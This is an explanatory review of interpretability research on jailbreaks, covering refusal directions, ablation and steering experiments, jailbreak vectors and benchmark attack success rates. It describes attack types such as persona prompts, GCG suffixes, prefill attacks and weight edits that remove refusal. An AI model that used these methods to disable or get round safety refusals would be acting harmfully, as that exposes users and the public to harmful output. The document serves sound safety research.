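# Activation patterns of jailbreak attacks in language models, and what happens when they are amplified or suppressed

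## Background: refusal, jailbreaks, and how activations are read and changed

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker usually keeps the request the same and changes its form or the text around it. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A jailbreak produces activations that differ in regular ways from those the bare request produces. Researchers measure these differences, and also strengthen or weaken them while the model runs to see whether its answer changes. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so most of this work uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

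### Refusal training and what counts as a jailbreak

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, including harmful knowledge. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of requests. Typically, they collect judgements from people or another AI model about which of several answers is better, and adjust the model's parameters to make the better kind of answer more likely, such as a refusal when someone asks for help with a crime.

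Training of this sort seems to leave the harmful knowledge in place. Lee and colleagues, cited in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), studied direct preference optimization, a common way of training on such judgements. They found that it taught a model only a small offset, spread over its layers, which kept toxic text out of its answers. The model still contained the toxic material and could revert to it.

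Most later work fits the definition of a jailbreak in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). An attacker has a request P that the model refuses, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack succeeds if the model responds to P′ with an on-topic answer to P. Under this definition, a jailbreak is an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The distinction between attempt and success matters when measuring activations, because the model may still refuse a prompt that looks like a jailbreak.

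### Kinds of attack

Five kinds of attack recur in the research on activations. Persona attacks tell the model to speak as a character who is free of its usual rules. The best known, DAN, spread on social media soon after ChatGPT appeared. Fictional framing sets the request inside a story or a poem. Persuasive rewriting rewords the request so that it seems legitimate, and PAIR automates this by having a second language model revise the wording over several rounds. Code and cipher disguises hide the request in a program (CodeAttack is the usual example) or in an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Suffix attacks add a string of tokens after the request, chosen by a search algorithm to make the model more likely to answer. The standard algorithm is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and its suffixes generally look like gibberish.

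A more formal classification comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes benchmarks for AI systems. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, sort attacks into four families:

- Perturbation changes the surface of a request and keeps its meaning, through misspellings, paraphrase or an optimised suffix.
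- Encoding Abuse hides the request in an encoding or a rigid format.
- Overt Carriers are open attempts to override the rules, role-play among them.
- Composition & Ordering depends on how the parts of a prompt fit together, for instance a harmless scenario with the harmful request at its core.

The families divide into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and each attack must be assigned to exactly one mechanism. The scheme covers only single prompts. It leaves out attacks that unfold over a conversation, tampering with training data, and instructions hidden in documents that a model retrieves.

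*Guarding the Guardrails* instead sorts jailbreaks into seven families, including persuasion, privilege escalation and cognitive overload. Unlike MLCommons, it counts data poisoning as a jailbreak strategy. In both schemes, a "mechanism" is a way of writing a prompt. Two attacks from one family may or may not do the same thing inside a model, and MLCommons could not test this because its method assumes no access to the model's internals.

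In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then under eleven published attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them. It was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, 32.8% for structured wrappers, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encodings, direct overrides and perturbations. The figure for encodings may be low only because some models could not decode the prompt. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, which Maple and colleagues could not explain from their data.

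### Two hypotheses about why jailbreaks succeed

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, and much of the later research tests one or the other, sometimes without saying so.

The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a harmful request can include a harmless-looking instruction to open the answer with an agreeable phrase. The model complies because training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions. In the text the model learned from, a refusal very rarely follows such a phrase, so the model continues with the harmful answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable phrase with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful content.

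*Mismatched generalization* occurs when a model can follow instructions in an unusual form but its refusal behavior doesn't carry over to that form. This happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, a large model learns from internet text to follow instructions written in Base64, but its safety training probably contained no Base64 requests, so it never learned to refuse harmful requests in that form.

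The evidence for the two ideas is suggestive. Wei and colleagues used them to design new attacks, tested these on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and reported success on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing. These results show that the ideas are good guides to where models break, but not what happens inside a model when it breaks, because Wei and colleagues used a chat interface and could see only text. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described their account as a prominent hypothesis and noted that the reasons for the failures were insufficiently understood.

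Activations offer a way to test this. If objectives compete, the activations should show signs that the request is harmful, even though the model answers it. If safety training has failed to generalise, those signs should be weak or missing from the start. Neither prediction follows strictly from its hypothesis, since pressure to comply might also weaken the signs of harm, but measurements can distinguish between the two predicted patterns.

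### Where researchers read activations

Current language models consist of a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models these experiments use. For each token of the prompt, the model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. In this report, an activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token, for example at layer 12 for the last token of the request.

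The choice of token position matters because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The *last instruction token*, the final token of the user's request, is therefore the earliest position where activations can reflect the whole request. Chat software wraps each message in a fixed template, which adds a few tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. These *post-instruction tokens* are identical for every prompt, so any difference in activations between two prompts at these positions must come from earlier tokens.

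*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in extracting a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at a post-instruction token. The strength of the harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, and the strength of the refusal direction tracks whether it is about to refuse. Papers define these positions differently. Ball and colleagues use "last instruction token" for the tag that closes the user's message, which Chua and colleagues would count as post-instruction.

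### The arithmetic of directions

Most of the experiments rest on a few operations with vectors. The starting point is the *difference in means*. A researcher runs the model on a set of prompts that have some property and on a contrasting set that lacks it, records the activation x at the same layer and token position each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of x over prompts with the property) − (mean of x over prompts without it)

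Dividing v by its own length gives a vector r of length 1, which keeps the direction and discards the size.

The direction's meaning depends on the two sets of prompts being contrasted. Chua and colleagues take 300 harmful prompts from one collection and 300 harmless prompts from another, so their direction could also reflect other systematic differences between the collections, such as length or style. Ball and colleagues guard against this by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words. A jailbreak vector uses a different contrast. It is the mean activation with a given jailbreak added to a request, minus the mean without it.

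With a direction in hand, one can ask how strongly a new activation points along it. The *projection* of x on r is the dot product r·x: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. *Cosine similarity* divides out the lengths:

cos(r, x) = (r·x) / (|r| |x|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. Researchers use it to compare two directions as well as to score an activation. In several thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.4 is a substantial overlap, although it would be unremarkable in two dimensions.

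Two further operations change the activation while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of a vector:

x becomes x + c·v

where c sets the strength, and a negative c subtracts. *Directional ablation* removes whatever component the activation has along r:

x becomes x − (r·x)r

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount. Ablation takes a different amount from each one and always leaves a projection of zero.

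Suppose that, in two dimensions, the average activation is (1, 0) on harmless requests and (4, 4) on harmful ones. The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction r is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 and the harmless average to 0.6. If a jailbroken version of a harmful request lands at (4, 1), its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. This is roughly halfway between the two averages, so along this direction the jailbroken request looks much less harmful than the average harmful request.

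Two activations can have the same cosine similarity with r but different projections onto it. The jailbroken prompt's activation has a cosine of 0.78 with r. An activation at (8, 2) would have the same cosine, but because it is twice as long, its projection would be 6.4, which is higher than the harmful average. Papers that report different measures are therefore not always comparable.

Steering can raise the jailbroken prompt's projection onto r again. Adding 0.48 times v moves the point to (5.44, 2.92), where the projection is back to 5.6. This restores only the component along r, so the point does not return to (4, 4), and any other changes the jailbreak made remain.

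Ablation moves the jailbroken prompt to (2.08, −1.56). It moves the harmful and harmless averages to the same point, (0.64, −0.48), because they differed only along r. Later layers can therefore no longer process the two averages differently. The jailbroken prompt remains some distance from that point because the jailbreak also shifted it perpendicular to r, in a direction that the contrast between harmful and harmless requests does not capture.

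### Probes and sparse features

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. Non-linear probes are small neural networks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) used both in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* because they thought earlier work had relied too heavily on linear methods. A probe's label can stay the same even when an activation has moved a long way. In the example, a linear probe with weights r and a threshold of 3.1, midway between the two averages, would still label the jailbroken prompt harmful, although the prompt's projection had dropped from 5.6 to 3.2.

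Probes and differences in means both begin with a property that the researcher has chosen. *Sparse features* come from the opposite approach. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors out of a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the f's are the dictionary entries, and almost all of the strengths a are zero for any one activation. A transcoder is similar, but learns to reproduce what one component of the model outputs from what that component receives. Each dictionary entry is a feature. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "weapons" or "apology". The label is an interpretation and can be wrong, and the sum never matches the activation exactly, so part of what the model computes escapes the dictionary.

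### Counting successes

Nearly every result about jailbreaks depends at some point on the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge marks as producing a harmful answer. The judge is usually another language model, and there is no agreed standard for what it should count. Maple and colleagues, reviewing published attacks for the MLCommons benchmark, found at least three thresholds in use: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt to respond, or its response achieves the harmful purpose. Wei and colleagues, for example, counted any on-topic answer without scoring its accuracy. The same answers can yield very different rates depending on the threshold.

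Judges also make mistakes, and jailbroken answers are harder to judge than ordinary ones because they often take the form of fiction, code or cipher. The automated judge that Maple and colleagues used in the v1.0 benchmark missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones when they checked it against human labels. At those rates, 100 answers of which 20 were unsafe would get an ASR of about 47%. The rates cannot have held across the whole benchmark, because flagging 37.9% of all safe answers would have made the overall ASR higher than the reported 18.65%. The errors must therefore vary with the attack and the model, which makes attacks harder to compare.

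Smaller studies can partly make up for this by reading the answers. Ball and colleagues scored their attacks with Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3, then dropped one attack on two of the four models they studied after manual inspection showed that those two often just repeated the harmful question.

### What correlation and intervention can each show

Measurements with projections, probes or features are correlational. They can show, for example, that successful jailbreaks have lower projections on some direction than failed ones, but not that the lower projections cause the success. A probe might separate successful from failed prompts by detecting the wording of one popular template that often succeeds. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out attacks, which are types of jailbreak left out of the training data. Good results on these attacks make the template explanation less likely, but they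 don't show that the pattern the probe detects causes jailbreaks to succeed.

Interventions can show that changing a component is enough to change the output, as when a researcher steers along a direction or ablates it and the model switches from refusing to answering. Real jailbreaks may still work differently. In the two-dimensional example, ablation sets every projection to zero, below even the harmless average of 0.6, and perhaps no prompt a person could write would put the model in that state. The evidence that jailbreaks work through a direction is stronger if successful jailbreaks lower the projection onto it and raising the projection again during a jailbreak restores the refusal.

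An intervention also needs a control, because almost any large enough disturbance can stop a jailbreak. Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had already succeeded (100% ASR) and subtracted a random vector of the same length as their jailbreak vectors. This lowered the ASR to between 57% and 71%, depending on the model. For one persona attack on Qwen1.5 14B Chat, the ASR fell to 30% because the model's answers broke off after a few words. Such fragments count as failed attacks even though the model did not refuse.

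## Experiments that remove or add the refusal direction

Much of the work on refusal inside language models builds on experiments by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model they found a direction that they could ablate to make the model answer harmful requests, or add to make it refuse harmless ones.

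### How Arditi and colleagues found the direction

For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between their mean activations at every layer and every post-instruction token. A model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens therefore yields 160 candidate directions. They then tested each candidate on another 32 instructions of each kind. A candidate qualified if adding it pushed the model towards refusing harmless instructions and ablating it barely changed the model's output on them. Of the qualifying candidates, they kept the one whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful instructions.

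They also excluded the last fifth of the layers. Those layers come just before the model chooses its next word, so ablating a direction found there could stop refusals merely by blocking the words that usually begin them.

The refusal direction is therefore the best of many candidates, and most of the others may be poor. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to newer models and found that for many of them, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, ablating most of the candidates damaged the model's other behaviour too much.

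### What ablation and addition did

Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction at every layer and token position, because later layers could otherwise have reintroduced it. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The models normally refused most of these requests, but removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, and a separate model acting as judge marked many of the answers as unsafe.

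For the opposite test, the researchers added the difference in means to the activations at a single layer while each model read 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these too, including one that declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

They also made the ablation permanent by editing the parameters of six models, which has the same effect on the activations as ablating the direction while the model runs. They tested these models on a different set of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that chat software places before the conversation.

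| Model | ASR with default system prompt | ASR without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made a very large difference to Llama 2 but little difference to Qwen. Llama 2's default prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content. The ablated model may still have declined because it was following these instructions, and following instructions may not depend on the refusal direction.

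Removing the refusal direction reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It fell further, from 61.8% to 59.5%, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Other models also scored lower on that test. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a good answer resembles a refusal, so the ablation may have removed behavior that the test rewards.

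Wollschläger and colleagues measured larger drops in TruthfulQA scores in newer models, between 3.0 and 8.3 percentage points. Using a direction optimised to have fewer side effects reduced the drops by about 40% on average, so part of the damage came from using an imprecise direction.

### Three claims behind "a single direction"

People often summarise these results by saying that a single direction mediates refusal. This can mean that ablating one direction is enough to switch refusal off, that the model stores refusal in one direction, or that jailbreaks work by suppressing that direction. These claims need separate evidence. Even if ablating one direction switches refusal off, the model may also store refusal in other directions, and jailbreaks may work in other ways.

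### Whether one direction is enough to switch refusal off

The ablation experiments support this claim for most of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested. The Llama 2 results with a system prompt are one limit, and the larger models in the newer Qwen3 family are another. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) extracts several refusal directions from each Qwen3 model and ablates one, three or five of them. Ablating one direction was enough in the smaller models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. In Qwen3 8B, at least three directions had to be ablated before the attack success rate passed 50%.

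Size alone can't explain this, since Arditi and colleagues switched off refusal with one direction in a model nine times larger. The Qwen3 models also differ from the older ones in training, and the two studies extract their directions by different methods. A direction that fails in Qwen3 8B might not be the best one available.

The effect of ablating a refusal direction also depends heavily on the prompts used to find it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that models tend to refuse. Some sets contained harmful requests. Others contained requests that were too vague to answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person. They ablated each direction and measured the share of previously refused prompts that the model no longer refused. For the direction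 from a general set of safety prompts, this share was 12.5% in Qwen 7B, 14.1% in Llama 3 8B and 1.8% in Gemma 2 9B. For a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets, it was 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%.

The low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who had tested two of the same models, and with the paper's own text, which describes safety refusals as collapsing when that direction is ablated. The result for the mixed direction is clearer. Ablating this single vector removed most refusals of many kinds. This is good evidence that one direction can be enough to switch refusal off, even though the paper argues against a single refusal direction.

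### Whether the model stores refusal in one direction

Suppose a model has several refusal mechanisms that all depend on one signal. Ablating the signal would disable them all, although the model doesn't store refusal in one place. To look for further mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They began with a random vector and adjusted it step by step to meet three aims:

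- Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests.
- Adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.
- Ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A *cone* is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding together a few basis vectors in non-negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

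With two perpendicular basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. Directions in the cone can't contain negative amounts of a basis vector, because adding a basis vector strengthens refusal and subtracting it would weaken refusal. The optimisation was meant to find perpendicular basis vectors such that every direction in the cone would control refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew, and they did so faster in the smaller Qwen 2.5 models. The larger models have longer activation vectors, which may leave room for more perpendicular directions that affect refusal.

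A cone could still surround a single true refusal direction, and its vectors might work only because they overlap with that direction. The squared cosines between one direction and five perpendicular basis vectors add up to at most 1, so at least one of the five has a squared cosine of 0.2 or less. If an activation points along the true direction, ablating that basis vector leaves at least 80% of the activation's squared length. Some directions in a large cone should therefore work poorly if there is only one true direction, and this was observed. The cones alone therefore don't show how many mechanisms there are.

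Perpendicular directions can also depend on each other inside the model. If r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, ablating v leaves the projection onto r unchanged at that layer:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

But the next layer takes the altered activation as input and may now add less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect with a refusal direction they had optimised to be perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

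They therefore defined a stricter condition, *representational independence*, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. To find such pairs, they added a penalty to the optimisation whenever ablating one direction changed how strongly the other appeared at the last token of a harmful prompt. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference in means and all directions already found.

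This produced several directions, each less effective than the one before. Ablating any of them still raised the ASR well above the level reached with a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues also ablated several at once. The ASR rose with each direction they included, and with four or more it exceeded the ASR from ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. The results suggest that the independent directions don't all reflect a single mechanism, because combining them should then have helped much less.

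This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but the searches may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference-in-means direction to generate the example answers and refusals that guided every search, so all the directions were optimised towards the same outputs.

In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, so they overlapped substantially but were far from identical. The directions for harmful requests were more similar to each other than to those for vague or impossible requests.

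When Joad and colleagues added these directions to the activations, the models refused in different styles. The direction from prompts that treated the model as a person led it to stress that it was not human, while safety directions led it to mention harm or the law. The refusal rates were nearly the same, and Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 directions act as one control. But the steering was so strong that the models usually refused over 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts, which left little room for differences to appear. At weaker settings, Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts, though the directions for vague and impossible requests took effect more gradually. Overlapping sparse features may explain the similarity, since the different kinds of refusal shared a core of features and each added a few of its own.

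Other evidence suggests that refusal has one large component with smaller ones around it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks and examined how its activations shifted. One dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller directions corresponded to features of the prompt, such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and some of them strengthened or weakened the dominant one. This suggests that a fictional frame could affect refusal indirectly, through the smaller directions.

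*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. It counts the perpendicular directions needed to account for 80% of the variation in activations within each group. The mistaken refusals needed substantially more, so ablating a few directions may not be enough to correct them. But activations can vary along many directions that have no effect on whether the model refuses.

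Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, searched small Qwen models for a direction that separates refusals from compliance. No single direction from matched contrasts scored above 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none could steer the model. A linear probe trained on the whole activation reached about 0.85. Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over several dimensions. However, a linear probe's weights also form a single direction, so the gap may be partly because averaging is a poor way to find that direction. In another small model, SmolLM2, a single direction did carry the decision.

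The way developers write refusals may help explain why one component is so large. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, notes that many refusals in training data open with the same words. Training a model to produce the first token of a refusal pushes its last-layer activation towards the vector for that token, so if every refusal starts with the same token, every example pushes in a similar direction.

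Labunets measures this concentration with the *stable rank* of a matrix, here one whose rows record the first token of each refusal. Stable rank is 1 when all the rows lie along one line, and it rises as they spread more evenly over several directions. For this matrix it has a simple formula:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with the same token, and 10 if ten first tokens are equally common. The formula describes only the training targets, and the rest of the model affects whether the activations show the same spread, so Labunets tested this in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. When the training refusals had more varied openings, the activation changes had a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction removed less of the refusal behaviour. If this holds in larger models, one direction dominates partly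 because the training data is repetitive, and developers could reduce that dominance.

### Whether jailbreaks suppress the direction

Ablation alone can't show how real jailbreaks work, so Arditi and colleagues also examined one GCG-style suffix that got Qwen 1.8B to answer many harmful requests. They ran the model on harmful requests with no suffix, with the optimised suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the refusal direction.

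The similarity stayed high for the bare requests and those with random suffixes. It fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimised suffix. The result with random suffixes shows that extra tokens alone don't explain the drop.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drop by examining the model's attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token. These heads attended mainly to the harmful request when it appeared alone. Adding the suffix shifted their attention to the suffix, and they wrote much less along the refusal direction. They therefore carried less information about the harmful words to the place where the answer begins.

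This result connects ablation to a real attack, since the suffix used only text to suppress the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had earlier suppressed by changing activations directly. But the evidence that this suppression causes the jailbreak is only correlational, because they did not add the direction back while the suffix was present to see whether the refusal returned. They also note that they studied one suffix on one model. Attacks that use a persona or a rewritten request might work differently.

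Later measurements cover more attacks, with mixed results. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between activations and the refusal direction falls markedly when models process jailbreak prompts. Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B, using only prompts that had succeeded. DAN and CodeAttack lowered the projection onto the refusal direction. PAIR, which rewrites the request persuasively, left the refusal direction active and instead lowered a separate signal that the request was harmful. Chua and colleagues say in their summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their measurements of PAIR contradict this.

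If refusal has several mechanisms, an attack might also suppress a direction that the standard measurement misses. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether a prompt could do this by training GCG suffixes to reduce activation along one of their independent directions. The suffixes reduced it greatly and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the same direction. A prompt can therefore suppress this mechanism, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks do, because these suffixes were optimised for it.

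In a *prefill attack*, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, usually an agreeable phrase, and the model continues from there. Kwon found that this cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The attack can't work by suppressing the refusal signal in the prompt, because words placed in the answer come too late to change the prompt's activations. Any refusal signal formed by the end of the prompt was still there when the model complied. The attack could still reduce activation along the refusal direction at the answer's tokens, which measurements taken at the end of the prompt would miss.

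## Experiments with one vector for each type of jailbreak

Arditi and colleagues started from the refusal direction and examined how one attack affected it. Ball and colleagues started from the attacks instead, building a jailbreak vector for each type and comparing the vectors. They then subtracted the vectors from jailbroken prompts to see whether the model would refuse again, and added them to plain harmful requests to see whether it would stop refusing.

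Their 2024 preprint covers 25 types of jailbreak and four models. The version they published in March 2026 has one more type and three more models, and a few of its figures differ slightly.

### How Ball and colleagues built the vectors

Ball and colleagues collected 352 harmful requests and combined each with the different jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreak types come from Wei and colleagues, including personas, restrictions on style, instructions to write a Wikipedia article, and prompts that place the harmful question between harmless tasks. Ball and colleagues added requests in Italian, prompts that split the question into pieces, and GCG suffixes. They left out Base64, a letter-substitution cipher, and attacks that need a system prompt or several turns of conversation. Without Base64 and the cipher, the collection lacks the clearest examples of mismatched generalization.

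The main experiments use four open-weight models, Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B Chat and MPT 7B Chat, which refuse most of the plain requests but often comply when a jailbreak is added. Each jailbreak vector comes from the model's middle-layer activations on 282 pairs of prompts, taken at the tag that closes the user's message. Both prompts in a pair contain the same request, but only one includes the jailbreak, so the topic of the request largely cancels out and the vector reflects what the jailbreak adds. Ball and colleagues kept the other 70 requests for testing.

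The researchers built vectors mainly for jailbreak types that worked reasonably well, because a vector from an attack that fails would reveal little about jailbreaking. They used 13 types on each Vicuna model, 12 on Qwen and 14 on MPT. On Vicuna 13B, the attack success rate (ASR) of these types ranges from 26% for an attack that demands a rigid data format to 97% for a persona called AIM.

The researchers first reused existing GCG suffixes, which succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B. When a reader questioned this figure in the comments on *Jailbreak steering generalization* (Ball and Panickssery, 2024), a short summary of the project, Panickssery replied that they had relied too much on the claim that suffixes carry over to other models and requests. The researchers then optimised a separate suffix for each request, which raised the ASR on Vicuna 13B to 86%.

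### Clusters and similarities

In the preprint, Ball and colleagues plotted the activation changes using principal component analysis, which finds the few perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Changes caused by the same type of jailbreak formed a cluster. For most types this is unsurprising, because the text around the request is always the same. But the GCG prompts also formed a cluster, although each had a different suffix that made no sense to a human reader. Perhaps the model represents all unreadable text similarly, which would explain the cluster but not why the suffixes work.

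In the Vicuna models, jailbreak types with related meanings lay close together, with style restrictions in one region, evil personas in another, and fictional settings in a third. The pattern was weaker in Qwen and MPT. Ball and colleagues warn that similarity in meaning does not determine whether two attacks work in the same way. The plots are not in the published version.

A more direct measure is the cosine similarity between the vectors, which was positive for every pair. According to the preprint, most values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, with the Wikipedia attacks somewhat lower. The published version gives averages between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model.

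These are high values for vectors with thousands of entries, but activations in language models tend to point in similar directions, which could make even unrelated vectors look similar. Ball and colleagues therefore built two vectors for comparison. One contrasts harmful requests in Italian with the same requests in English, a change that rarely jailbreaks the models. The other contrasts happy statements with sad ones. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, although the gap was smaller in MPT.

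There is another possible source of similarity, because every jailbreak vector subtracts the same average, that of the plain requests. Let p be this average, and let a and b be the averages for two attacks. Suppose that all three have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, so that the attacks have nothing in common. The jailbreak vectors are a − p and b − p, and

cos(a − p, b − p) = |p|² / (√2|p| × √2|p|) = 0.5

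Two unrelated attacks could therefore reach the observed level of similarity just because both move the activations away from where plain requests lie.

The activations might be moving away from refusal, or just away from those of a single short question, since nearly every jailbreak surrounds the plain request with other text. Neither comparison vector rules out the second explanation, because an Italian request is still one short question and the happiness vector doesn't involve the plain requests at all. A better comparison would be a prompt that adds text but fails as a jailbreak. The collection contains some, such as a set of rules inviting the model to apologise and add warnings, which had an ASR of 5% on Vicuna 13B, but Ball and colleagues report no vector for it. The cosines alone therefore can't show that the attacks share anything relevant to refusal, and the main evidence for a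 shared mechanism comes from steering.

### What subtracting and adding the vectors did

For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful jailbreaks that they had not used to build that type's vector. They subtracted one jailbreak vector at a time from the activations at every token position. To count how many jailbreaks still worked, they used an automated judge and read the answers themselves.

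They first scaled all the vectors to the same length. Otherwise, a vector might seem more effective only because it was longer. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) corrects for this in the same way.

In the opposite experiment, they added the vectors while the model read the 70 plain harmful requests set aside for testing. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the jailbreak vectors for each model, next to the ASR for a random vector.

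| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector added | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13.1% | 66.2% | 34.3–82.9% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–13.9% | 56.5% | 42.9–88.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.8% | 61.3% | 27.1–92.9% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0–10.7% | 71.4% | 41.4–68.6% | 18.6% |

The subtraction figures are averages over all types of jailbreak, so in many cases the vector came from one attack and the prompt from another. Although the GCG vector came from unreadable suffixes, it stopped every jailbreak in the test sets for both Vicuna models and Qwen, including the personas and the style restrictions.

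The results for individual pairs of attacks are less even. Subtracting a vector stopped all 20 jailbreaks of its own type in 50 of the 52 combinations of vector and model, but it worked less reliably on other types. In the worst case, 55% of the jailbreaks with one style restriction still worked on MPT after a Wikipedia vector was subtracted. Each pair was tested on only 20 prompts, so a single prompt changes the result by five percentage points, but the gap suggests that the match between vector and attack has some effect.

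The three Llama models in the published version are harder to jailbreak, so only two or three attacks succeeded often enough to test. One of these, which combined a hypothetical scenario, instructions not to refuse and an optimised suffix, had an ASR of 78% to 95%. When a jailbreak vector was subtracted, 0% to 18% of the successful jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57% to 85% for a random vector. These figures are rough because they come from only 37 to 50 jailbreaks per model, but they show that the effect isn't limited to models that are easy to jailbreak.

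Ball and colleagues found that the jailbreak vectors reduced Qwen's ASR much more at layers 15 and 25 than at layer 4. At layer 4, the ASR was still 63% to 74%, only slightly below the random vector's 77%. At layers 15 and 25, it was 0.4% to 28%. Different attacks may differ in the early layers and have a common effect only later. But steering tends to work best in the middle layers for other purposes too, so the weak result at layer 4 may have little to do with jailbreaks.

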